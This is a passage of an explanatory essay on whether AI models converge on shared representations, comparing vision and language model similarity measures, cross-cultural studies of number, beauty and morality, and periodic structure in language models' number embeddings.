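Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video with text gave a similar pattern. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement on how far apart those neighbours were.

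They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on one overall geometry. This is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours and still disagree on distances, as the sofa example shows. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero, and Gröger and colleagues report little evidence for global convergence but do not claim to have ruled it out.

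*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Suppose a representation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, such as "animal" or "woolly". Two models might detect the same attributes but weight them differently. Objects with many attributes in common would then be neighbours in both models, although the distances would differ. On this account, part of the effect of width is genuine, because a wider network has room to represent the attributes with less interference between them.

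They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly as it would if each further occurrence of a word in the corpus reduced random error. Agreement between models therefore depends partly on how often people write about something. Models could disagree about a concept because few people mention it, even if it reflects the structure of the world.

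### Larger collections of images

In a collection of 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a larger collection can change whether two models agree on neighbours. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model might both match a car with the only other car. With millions of images, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so the models no longer agree even though each has found a closer match.

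Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours, first to a million images and then to 15 million. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k = 10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k = 1$.

The chance level also falls as the collection grows, and 0.008 is still far above it. But beating chance is weak evidence that two models share a representation. A better comparison is with pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same large collections. A larger collection therefore doesn't make the score collapse for every pair of networks.

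The score for images and captions stayed stable when $k$ grew with the collection, always equal to 1 percent of its items. Ten neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are also about 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test measured broad categories. They think the same applies to the "local" neighbourhoods of Gröger and colleagues, which were just as large.

Whether better language models match the vision model more closely also depends on this scale. With a million images, they did not when the comparison used ten neighbours, but they did when it again used the nearest 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, in the original setting. Similarity levelled off among the models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge tests, although the earlier trend partly continued for two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. The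 set of vision models was fixed, so similarity might rise further with better ones.

Short captions may leave out too much. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions gave higher scores. Koepke and colleagues had a model write captions of up to 500 words for another collection of images, and scores stopped rising at around 100 to 250 words. With captions of that length, they compared vision and language models using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates all the distances between embeddings in one model with those in the other. The RSA scores were only 51 to 58 percent of those between two vision models. The corresponding figure for CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions in which the embeddings vary most, was 83 to 92 percent.

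This is hard to reconcile with a single shared representation, at least for the models tested. Two vision models agree with each other on fine distinctions, and so do two language models, so the distinctions are not just noise. Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature perceives it. A tick perceives mainly differences in temperature and a bat mainly echoes, even when they live among the same trees.

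### Links without lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared mKNN, a measure of neighbours, with measures of overall geometry such as CKA. mKNN differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local rather than global and it ignores the distances that CKA uses. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which difference mattered.

They needed a global measure that ignores distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, the vision model's tree links wolf to husky, husky to poodle, poodle to sheep and sheep to sofa. The language model's tree links husky to poodle, poodle to wolf, wolf to sheep and sheep to sofa. The trees share two of their four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

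Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap rose with model size even after calibration, and it closely tracked mKNN (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that convergence is not limited to neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. Under a lenient rule, where a 10 percent mismatch reduces the weight by about 9 percent, the neighbour measure kept 85.6 percent of its score and the tree measure kept 83.0 percent. Under a much stricter rule, where a 1 percent mismatch reduces the weight by almost two thirds, the two measures kept 5.8 and 5.5 percent respectively.

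Some of this decline was inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the score. The increase with model size also became weaker, for both neighbours and trees, and this is more informative. It suggests that models' representations are much more similar in which things are related than in how closely those things are related.

### Criteria of different strength

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the earlier studies seem to conflict because they use tests of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on their order, which in turn is stronger than agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours. Some criteria, such as shared neighbours and shared trees, can't be ranked against each other, because a pair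 of models can pass either one and fail the other. Ordered this way, the criteria form a lattice, so the paper calls its proposal the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the lattice, where the criteria are strongest, but the evidence for it comes from weaker criteria near the bottom.

The trees add little information beyond each item's nearest neighbour. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, which is why both trees in the example link the sofa to the sheep. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by vision and language models were these nearest-neighbour links. The models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the study did not establish a trend with model size. This removes much of the support for global convergence that You and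 colleagues drew from the trees.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the test with larger collections, from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With $k = 10$, the typical mKNN score for vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the finer scale of comparison, and Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed number of neighbours becomes a finer test as the collection grows. Researchers still dispute how much agreement on broad categories should count as convergence.

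Their most important objection concerns calibration. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its embeddings really vary. If the two layers have effective dimensions $p_A$ and $p_B$, the average score with shuffled captions is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10 if both effective dimensions are 100, and about 0.39 if both are 400. When the procedure keeps the highest score over all layers, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if other layers produced the real match.

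Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.15, so the larger model now appears less similar. Shi and colleagues found such changes in real model families. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models:

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
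|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in model families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration didn't change the trend's direction in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

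This weakens the case against global convergence but is not strong evidence for it. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few for a reliable trend. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it wouldn't. The order of these two steps is therefore not the whole explanation.

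The trends can also depend on how the data is prepared, even the trend in shared neighbours (mKNN), which calibration does not change. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the embeddings before comparing them. Without this step, the trends in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

Vision and language models seem to differ in which things they represent as more alike, and not only in the scale of their distances. Shi and colleagues tested whether scale could explain the mismatch by looking for a rule that would convert one model's distances into the other's while keeping their order. For a typical pair, allowing the rule to be curved explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the difference than only stretching and shifting the distances.

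Some disagreements of this kind result from how the networks are trained. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks, linear autoencoders, to compress and reconstruct data. Without a penalty on large parameters, none of the pairs agreed on distances, however much data they had. With the penalty, they agreed reliably once there were enough examples. The data came from the same source in both cases, so two networks can disagree on distances even when they learn from the same source.

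### Human photographs with human captions

Comparing images with captions still gives better evidence about universal concepts than agreement between two language models, because DINOv2 learns from images without any text. If it groups photographs of trains together and a language model groups captions about trains together, the category does not exist only in language. This supports the view that medium-sized physical objects form natural groups.

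But people chose what to photograph, framed the subject and wrote captions about what they thought worth mentioning. A photograph of a train on Wikipedia, for example, usually shows the whole train, and its caption is unlikely to mention the ground beside the track. Both models learn from material that people had already divided into subjects, so their agreement on broad categories could come from the world or from what people tend to notice in it. The longer captions don't remove this problem, because the model that generated them was trained on human text.

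The measurements are even weaker evidence about beauty and morality. A photograph of a bullfight will probably have other bullfights as its nearest neighbours in a vision model, and so will its caption in a language model. The two models would then agree perfectly on this item by mKNN, whether the caption's writer thought bullfighting was an art or a cruelty. The score measures whether the models sort scenes similarly, not whether they judge them by similar standards.

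An average over a varied collection would also hide disagreement about a few moral or aesthetic concepts. Suppose ten of the 1,024 captions express a moral judgment and have the same overlap as the rest. If the models stopped sharing any neighbours for those ten, a score of 0.16 would fall by less than 0.002.

Researchers could instead compare language models with one another on a collection made up entirely of moral judgments, but those models all learned from human writing. A comparison with vision models would be difficult, because a picture of a bullfight doesn't show whether the bullfight is wrong.

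## What do human societies share in mathematics, beauty and morality?

If a model inherits its judgments from people, we need to know how much people agree with one another. Most psychology experiments are a poor guide because their participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) named WEIRD in *The Weirdest People in the World?*. Studies of small, remote societies are more informative, and the best-known studies of number come from the Amazon.

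### Approximate quantity

The Mundurukú, a group of about 7,000 people in Brazil, have number words only up to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues tested 55 of them and 10 French speakers for *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004). In one task, participants saw two sets of 20 to 80 dots and pointed to the larger. Even the youngest Mundurukú children were right 70.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. In another task, two sets of dots disappeared into a can, and participants judged whether the total was larger than a third set. Every group got at least 80.7 percent of these right.

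Both the Mundurukú and the French found the task harder when the ratio of the two quantities was closer to one. This pattern is characteristic of approximate estimation, in which errors grow in proportion to the quantity. Infants and many animals estimate in the same way.

Exact arithmetic gave a different result. Participants watched some dots leave a set of up to eight and pointed to the number remaining, which was 0, 1 or 2. The Mundurukú made almost no mistakes when the set began with fewer than four dots. When it began with eight, they were right 49.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The size of the set had little effect on the French participants' accuracy.

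The Mundurukú have a word for five, meaning roughly "a handful", but it did not give them an exact concept of five. They used it in only 28 percent of trials when shown five dots, and they also used it for six, seven, eight and nine. Pica and colleagues suggest that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine of pairing each object with the next word in a fixed list.

### Exact number among the Pirahã

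The Pirahã, another Amazonian group, have even fewer words for quantity. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reported tests on seven adults. Gordon laid out a row of batteries and asked each person to lay out the same number. They did well with two or three batteries but were right only about 75 percent of the time with more. In harder versions of the task, their accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets.

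Their answers were correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent of the target. That is 0.6 of a battery for a row of four and 1.2 for a row of eight, so someone estimating this way will often confuse eight with nine. College students' estimates vary about as much when they don't count. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities even as small as four or five. This is a strong version of Benjamin Lee Whorf's hypothesis that language determines what people can think.

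The participants may have misunderstood Gordon. MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a web page by a research group that later repeated the tests, describes a video in which someone tells a participant that Gordon "wants you to do it faster". The participants' answers were right on average, which shows they knew quantity mattered, but they might have thought an approximate match was good enough.

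Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, tested 14 Pirahã adults with spools of thread and balloons, after demonstrating each task. They found that the Pirahã language has no word for "one". When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, speakers used *hói*, which Gordon had translated as "one", for as many as six.

In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, Caleb Everett (2013) describes a retest with the same objects and 14 adults from another village. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 56 in each study.

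| Task | Frank and colleagues | Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row in view, side by side | 54 | 32 |
| Match a row in view, at right angles | 24 | 24 |
| Match a row after someone hides it | 24 | 24 |

The studies disagree only about the first task, which is the most important one. It doesn't require memory, so success shows people understand that one balloon too many is a mistake. Frank and colleagues suggested that the errors in Gordon's study occurred because his batteries rolled around on an uneven surface, but this cannot explain the errors in the retest, which used spools and balloons.

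Everett thinks the difference came from teaching. A linguist, Keren Madora, had lived in the village that Frank and colleagues visited and taught people there to count with invented number words. But number words should help most when people have to remember a quantity, and the two villages did equally badly with the hidden row. The participants also used none of the new words when Frank and colleagues asked them to name quantities. Practice may explain the difference better than the words do, since Madora's lessons included many exercises in recognising quantities.

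Other groups provide evidence that people can handle exact quantities without words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) describes research on Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for large exact numbers. The children did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on exact number tasks, often by using the spatial arrangement of the objects.

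Counting helps people match larger quantities exactly. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language can express numbers well beyond 40. Some Tsimane' can count only to about 20, and in harder matching tasks they seemed to switch from exact matching to estimating above the highest number they could count to. Others who speak the same language can count further, so the limit comes from what each person has learned.

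In their own study, da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language. An earlier description had put the limit of Awetý counting at five or ten, but the researchers found a shared system of exactly twenty number expressions. The Awetý speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on tasks that used quantities up to 20 and needed no spoken answer. Reports that a people cannot count may therefore result from incomplete fieldwork.

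### Counting systems and number lines

Systems for naming numbers vary much more than the ability to estimate does. Gordon mentions societies that count using 20 or 30 places on the body, and the Gumulgal of the South Seas, who reportedly counted 1, 2, 2+1, 2+2, 2+2+1. According to *Finger-Counting and Numerical Structure* (2021), the Mundurukú seem to use the hand for the amount it can hold rather than for its number of fingers.

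Numeral systems vary only within limits. *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* (2020) treats each system as a compromise between simplicity and informativeness. A system with three vague terms is easy to learn but conveys little, while a recursive system, which reuses a few words to build larger numbers, needs more rules but lets speakers name any quantity. Any creature that talks about quantities would face this trade-off, so the trade-off may be universal even though no single numeral system is.

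People also differ in how they arrange numbers in space. In a 2008 study, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked Mundurukú participants to place quantities on a line. The participants tended to space them logarithmically, so that equal ratios took up equal distances. On a line from 1 to 10, this puts about 3.2 in the middle, whereas even spacing puts 5.5 there. *Money counts* (2025) notes that participants with more schooling placed Portuguese number words evenly but still placed Mundurukú ones logarithmically. People may therefore space numbers logarithmically by default and learn to space them evenly.

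That default may not be universal among people. *More linear than log* (2022) describes how Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea placed quantities at one end of the line or the other. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (2012) concludes that they have number concepts without a number line. *Money counts* adds that people may solve the task by judging proportions, in which case their answers don't reveal an internal line.

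### Geometry without schooling

Cultures agree more closely on geometry. In *Core Knowledge of Geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2006), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues showed Mundurukú participants sets of six pictures. Five shared a property, such as parallel lines, and participants had to point to the "weird" or "ugly" one. They chose correctly 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.6 percent for guessing. They did well on right angles, parallel lines and circles, but poorly at distinguishing a shape from its mirror image.

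American children scored about the same and tended to find the same pictures hard. The scores of Mundurukú children on each picture accounted for 62 percent of the variation in the American children's scores. American adults did better than all of these groups, which suggests that education improves on a shared foundation.

In a second task, participants looked at a simple map of three containers and then searched for an object hidden in one of them. The Mundurukú succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, even when the map was at a different angle from the containers.

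In 2011, Izard, Pica and colleagues asked members of an Amazonian indigenous group about geometry that goes beyond visible shapes (*Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*). The participants were 22 adults and eight children from three remote villages, according to Science News' *Geometric minds skip school*. When the researchers described a perfectly flat surface, the participants' estimates of a triangle's angles added up to about 180 degrees. The participants also said that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, which nobody can check by looking because the lines never end.

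Izard's team sympathises with the view that evolution gave people some knowledge of space. The psychologist Nora Newcombe told Science News that early experience of moving around and handling objects is fundamental. If she is right, the case for a universal concept of flat space is stronger, because another learner that moved through the same space could acquire the concept without human genes.

### Consonance and rhythm

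Western listeners usually find consonant combinations of notes, such as C with the G above it, more pleasant than dissonant ones, such as C with C sharp. In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) played both kinds to Tsimane' listeners, whose own music has no harmony. The Tsimane' rated them equally pleasant. Listeners in the United States strongly preferred consonance, and people in a Bolivian town and in the capital, La Paz, had a weaker preference for it.

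Like the Americans, the Tsimane' preferred laughter to gasps and disliked the rough, beating sound that two very close frequencies produce. They could also tell consonant chords from dissonant ones.

A follow-up by McPherson and colleagues (2020) tested whether listeners heard two simultaneous notes as one sound. Both the Tsimane' and Americans mistook two notes for one more often when the frequencies formed simple ratios, as they do in consonant pairs. But this did not predict which combinations people in either group liked. The two groups hear consonance in a partly similar way, but they don't share the judgment that it is pleasant.

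Jacoby and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of rhythm across societies, testing 39 groups in 15 countries. Each participant heard a rhythm made of three random time intervals and tapped it back. A computer then played the participant's taps as the next rhythm to copy, and repeated this several times. Small errors accumulated until the rhythm settled into one that the person found easy to reproduce.

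In every group, these rhythms clustered around small whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2. The most common ratios varied between groups, often in line with local music. They varied much less among university students and online samples from Brazil and India, perhaps because these participants had heard more Western music. A study of students alone would have overestimated the agreement between groups. The task measures which rhythms people tend to reproduce, which may not be the ones they find beautiful.

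### Colours and faces

Colour words are the best-studied case of how people divide up what they see, though they are not direct evidence about beauty. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of 20 languages to pick the best examples of their colour words from a chart. The choices clustered in the same few places, and Berlin and Kay proposed that languages add colour words in a partly fixed order. Critics objected that most of the speakers lived around San Francisco and knew English.

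The World Color Survey collected names for 330 colour chips from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 speakers per language. Kay and Regier (2003) compared the results with artificial data in which they rotated each language's categories around the colour circle by a random amount. The real categories were much closer to one another across languages than the rotated ones.

Languages seem to agree less about the boundaries of colour categories than about their centres. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) studied the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour words. One, *nol*, covers both green and blue, and its boundary with the neighbouring category, *wor*, runs through what English speakers call green. In memory tests, the Berinmo were better at telling colours apart across the boundary between *nol* and *wor* than across the English boundary between green and blue,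 while English speakers showed the opposite pattern.

Langlois and colleagues (2000) reviewed many experiments and found that people from different cultures largely agreed on which faces were attractive. Little, Apicella and Marlowe (2007) found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, preferred symmetrical versions of faces more strongly than British participants did.

But when the same researchers tested average faces, made by blending several photographs, the Hadza preferred the more average Hadza faces and had no such preference for European ones. British participants preferred the more average faces of both kinds. A plausible explanation is that people like faces close to the average of those they have seen, and the Hadza had seen few Europeans. If so, all humans could share a preference for averageness, although the faces they prefer would differ from place to place.

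Other supposed universals have weaker support. Scott and colleagues (2014) compared 12 populations and found that preferences for very masculine men's faces and very feminine women's faces were strongest in urban, developed settings and weak or reversed elsewhere. A preference for symmetry is not universal outside faces either. Leder and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Is Not a Universal Law of Beauty*, asked artists, art historians and people without art training to rate abstract patterns. The untrained group preferred symmetrical patterns, while the experts found simple, asymmetrical ones more beautiful. All of them lived in the same society, so training alone may be enough to change the preference.

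### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's possessions. The researchers searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies and found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, all but one favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could be admired as a show of dominance.

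This is good evidence that societies rarely condemn cooperation itself, but it doesn't establish that all 60 have all seven values. The researchers found most of the values in most of the societies, and where a description didn't mention a value, the anthropologist may not have recorded it. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later used automated text analysis on descriptions of 256 societies and again found each value in a majority of them. The two studies share an author and rely on the same kind of source.

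The descriptions of the behaviours also make agreement more likely. Calling a division "fair" already implies approval, so two societies can both praise fairness even if one divides meat equally and the other gives the hunter more. The researchers looked only for cooperation, so they could not find out how much of morality, such as food taboos, lies outside it.

### Intentions and accidents

Western law usually treats deliberate harm as much worse than accidental harm. Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested how widely people share this distinction by reading short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. In the stories, someone stole, hit another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. Intentions affected people's judgements in every society, but how much they mattered, and for which offences, varied greatly. On Yasawa,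 an island in Fiji, they had relatively little effect.

A later experiment suggests that Yasawans do have the concept of an intention. McNamara and colleagues (2019) explain that Yasawans generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking. In the researchers' first study, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to cause harm. Other Yasawans, whom the researchers first prompted to think about thoughts instead of actions, judged the failed attempts more harshly. They could use intentions in moral judgment, but a local norm seems to discourage it.

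### Whom should the car save?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Worldwide, they tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

Countries fell into three clusters based on the strength of these preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and many Islamic countries, and the Southern one was largely Latin American. The Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young, and the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

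Visitors to the site chose to take part and were disproportionately young, educated men with internet access, so people who share few of the site's assumptions were probably missing. The site also required a choice and never offered the option of having the car treat everyone equally, so the experiment could not detect a preference for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020) found that when people had this option, most chose it for characteristics such as age and sex.

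A later study by Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. In every country, people were most willing to accept the death when someone diverted a trolley onto another track and least willing when someone pushed a man off a footbridge to stop it, although the proportion who approved of each action varied a good deal. However, all these participants were also online.

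### How general is a shared theme?

Across these studies, people tend to share general themes but rank and apply them differently. Morality fits this pattern best. People in very different places value cooperation, give some weight to intentions and would rather save more lives than fewer, but they disagree about how much each of these matters.

Beauty fits the pattern less well. Preferences for particular rhythms do vary around a common set of simple ratios, as the pattern would predict. But the Tsimane' lack the preference for consonance, rather than sharing it and ranking it lower. People share a way of hearing consonance, but only particular cultures prefer it.

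Societies differ mostly in how far they have developed mathematics. The Mundurukú and the French estimate in similar ways, but only the French routinely count beyond five. None of these studies found people who count carefully and reach a different total. Ranking and application affect what people choose to count or study, as the history of primes in China suggests, but not the answers they get.

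The pattern also depends on how loosely researchers describe a theme. They would find "respect for property" both in a village that lets a hungry stranger take fruit and in one that hangs him for it. A vague enough theme will turn up almost anywhere, but it won't show how a society judges a particular act. Claims of moral agreement are therefore more informative when they specify a choice, as the trolley studies do, than when they name a value.

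### Body, ancestry and contact

Even if every living society shared some preference, the human body might explain it. The common centres of colour categories, for example, probably depend partly on the human eye's three types of colour receptor. Many birds have four types, so they might divide colours differently even in the same environment.

Common ancestry is another possible explanation. All living people descend from populations in Africa, and a custom those populations had could have survived among their descendants without being necessary for human life. For the same reason, sixty related societies don't provide sixty independent pieces of evidence, although statistical methods can partly correct for this.

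Contact between societies can also create agreement where there was none. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025) describes Amazonian languages that traditionally had established words only for "one" and "two". Their speakers have borrowed many Spanish numerals, partly under economic pressure. If every such language did the same, a researcher who arrived later might find base ten throughout the region and attribute it to how human minds work, when it had actually spread through trade.

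Comparisons with other species can help separate these explanations. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025) reports that crows can recognise regular shapes, although non-human primates had failed in earlier tests. Crows are much more distantly related to us than monkeys are, so people and crows probably didn't inherit this ability from a common ancestor. The ability may be useful to many animals that navigate by sight, which would make it a better candidate for a universal concept than something found only in people. The evidence is weaker if the primates failed because of how researchers trained them.

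A universal concept can also be absent from some human societies. The Pirahã have no word for seven, and Gordon may be right that they have no exact concept of it, but seven balloons still match seven spools one to one. The rules of counting are therefore better evidence that exact number is universal than a survey of which societies count.

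## Which parts of a model's mathematics are human?

The rules of counting do not depend on who counts, but a language model learns about numbers from text that also reflects people's habits of writing them. Researchers have studied this mixture of rules and habits most closely for the whole numbers from 0 to 999, because several tokenisers make each of these a single token, which then has its own embedding in the model.

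### Peaks at two, five and ten

Fourier analysis finds regular repetition in a sequence, in this case the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order. To test for a period $T$, imagine a wheel that turns once every $T$ numbers. At each number, draw an arrow in the wheel's current direction, as long as the value at that number, and then add all the arrows together. If the values repeat every $T$ numbers, the arrows build up in one direction. Otherwise they mostly cancel. For embeddings $x(n)$ of the numbers from 0 to $N-1$, the sum is

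$$F(T) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

A peak is a period at which $|F(T)|^2$ is much larger than at neighbouring periods.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined that had learned from natural text. These systems included transformers (the kind of network behind most current language models) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, networks of other designs, and older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the corpus.

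Suppose a corpus mentions every multiple of 10 ten times and every other number once. On the wheel for period 10, all the multiples of 10 point the same way, so their extra mentions add up. They also add up for periods 5 and 2, because every multiple of 10 is a multiple of 5 and of 2. On the wheel for period 7, the multiples of 10 point in seven different directions and nearly cancel. So the habit of writing round numbers more often is enough to produce the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

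Fu and colleagues then tested whether the counts alone could produce the peaks in a network. They replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. In the new text, a week might have 40 days. A transformer trained on it had nearly the same peaks as one trained on the original.

### Finding the last digit

A peak does not show that a model has organised its numbers in a usable way. Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder after division by $T$. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

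$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A kappa of 0 means performance no better than chance, and 100 percent is perfect. The table compares three networks of similar size trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. An LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gated DeltaNet is a newer design of the same general kind.

| System | Odd or even ($T=2$) | Last digit ($T=10$) |
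|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Corpus counts alone | chance | chance |

The LSTM had an even larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, yet the probe could not find the last digit. A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose each number lies on a line at its last digit plus $B$ times the rest of the number, so that 23 is at $3 + 2B$. The size of the peak at period 10 does not depend on $B$. If $B$ is 0.001, then 3, 13 and 23 all lie very close to 3, so a probe can easily separate them from numbers ending in 4. If $B$ is 100, they lie at 3, 103 and 203, and numbers ending in all the other digits lie between them. A linear probe fails here because it can only cut the line into ten stretches, one for each digit. Fu and colleagues prove that a probe needs some periodic signal to succeed, but that even a very large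 peak does not guarantee success.

They also changed the training text in several ways to find out where the transformer learned about last digits. The peaks remained after every change, but the probe scores fell after some of them.

| Training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
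| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn at random | chance |

The transformer evidently used both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Perhaps numbers ending in 0 occur more often in estimates and those ending in 9 in prices, though the study did not examine particular contexts. The arrangement of numbers in a model depends on the network's design as well as its corpus. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM shortcuts that carry each layer's input past that layer, its kappa for the last digit rose from chance to 39 percent.

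### What would change in base twelve?

Models of the same general kind represent numbers very similarly. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Representational similarity analysis showed that every pair of models had more similar embeddings for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all eight models.

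"Universal" in that title means only that the eight tested models agree, and all of them learned from text in which people write numbers in base ten.

Fu and colleagues showed that the peaks are present in the corpus counts, and that the counts are enough to produce the peaks in a network. The explanation that the counts have this pattern because people write in base ten and favour round numbers is an inference, but a safe one, since 40 looks round in base ten and has no mathematical property that would make people mention it more often than 39 or 41.

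Changing the base tests part of this explanation. Fu and colleagues trained new networks only on sums of up to six digits. In base 10, probes could perfectly recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could do the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance, and the peaks fell at arbitrary periods.

Their explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem. When a base is the product of two numbers with no common factor, a number's remainders when divided by those two factors determine its remainder when divided by the base. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A network can therefore split addition in base 15 into two easier problems. It cannot do this in base 16, because $16 = 2^4$ has only one prime factor. This explanation is plausible, but one failure in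 one base is weak evidence for it. The last digit shows whether a number is even in base 16, just as it does in base 10, but the network trained in base 16 did not represent evenness in a form that the probe could find.

The results of Fu and colleagues suggest what to expect in base twelve, which they did not test. Writers who used it would presumably favour multiples of twelve, so by the wheel argument their writing should have peaks at periods 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2, and none at 5 or 10. For a network trained only on sums, the Chinese remainder theorem suggests that probes would recover remainders after division by 3, 4 and 12. If peaks at 5 and 10 appeared, the decimal explanation would be wrong.

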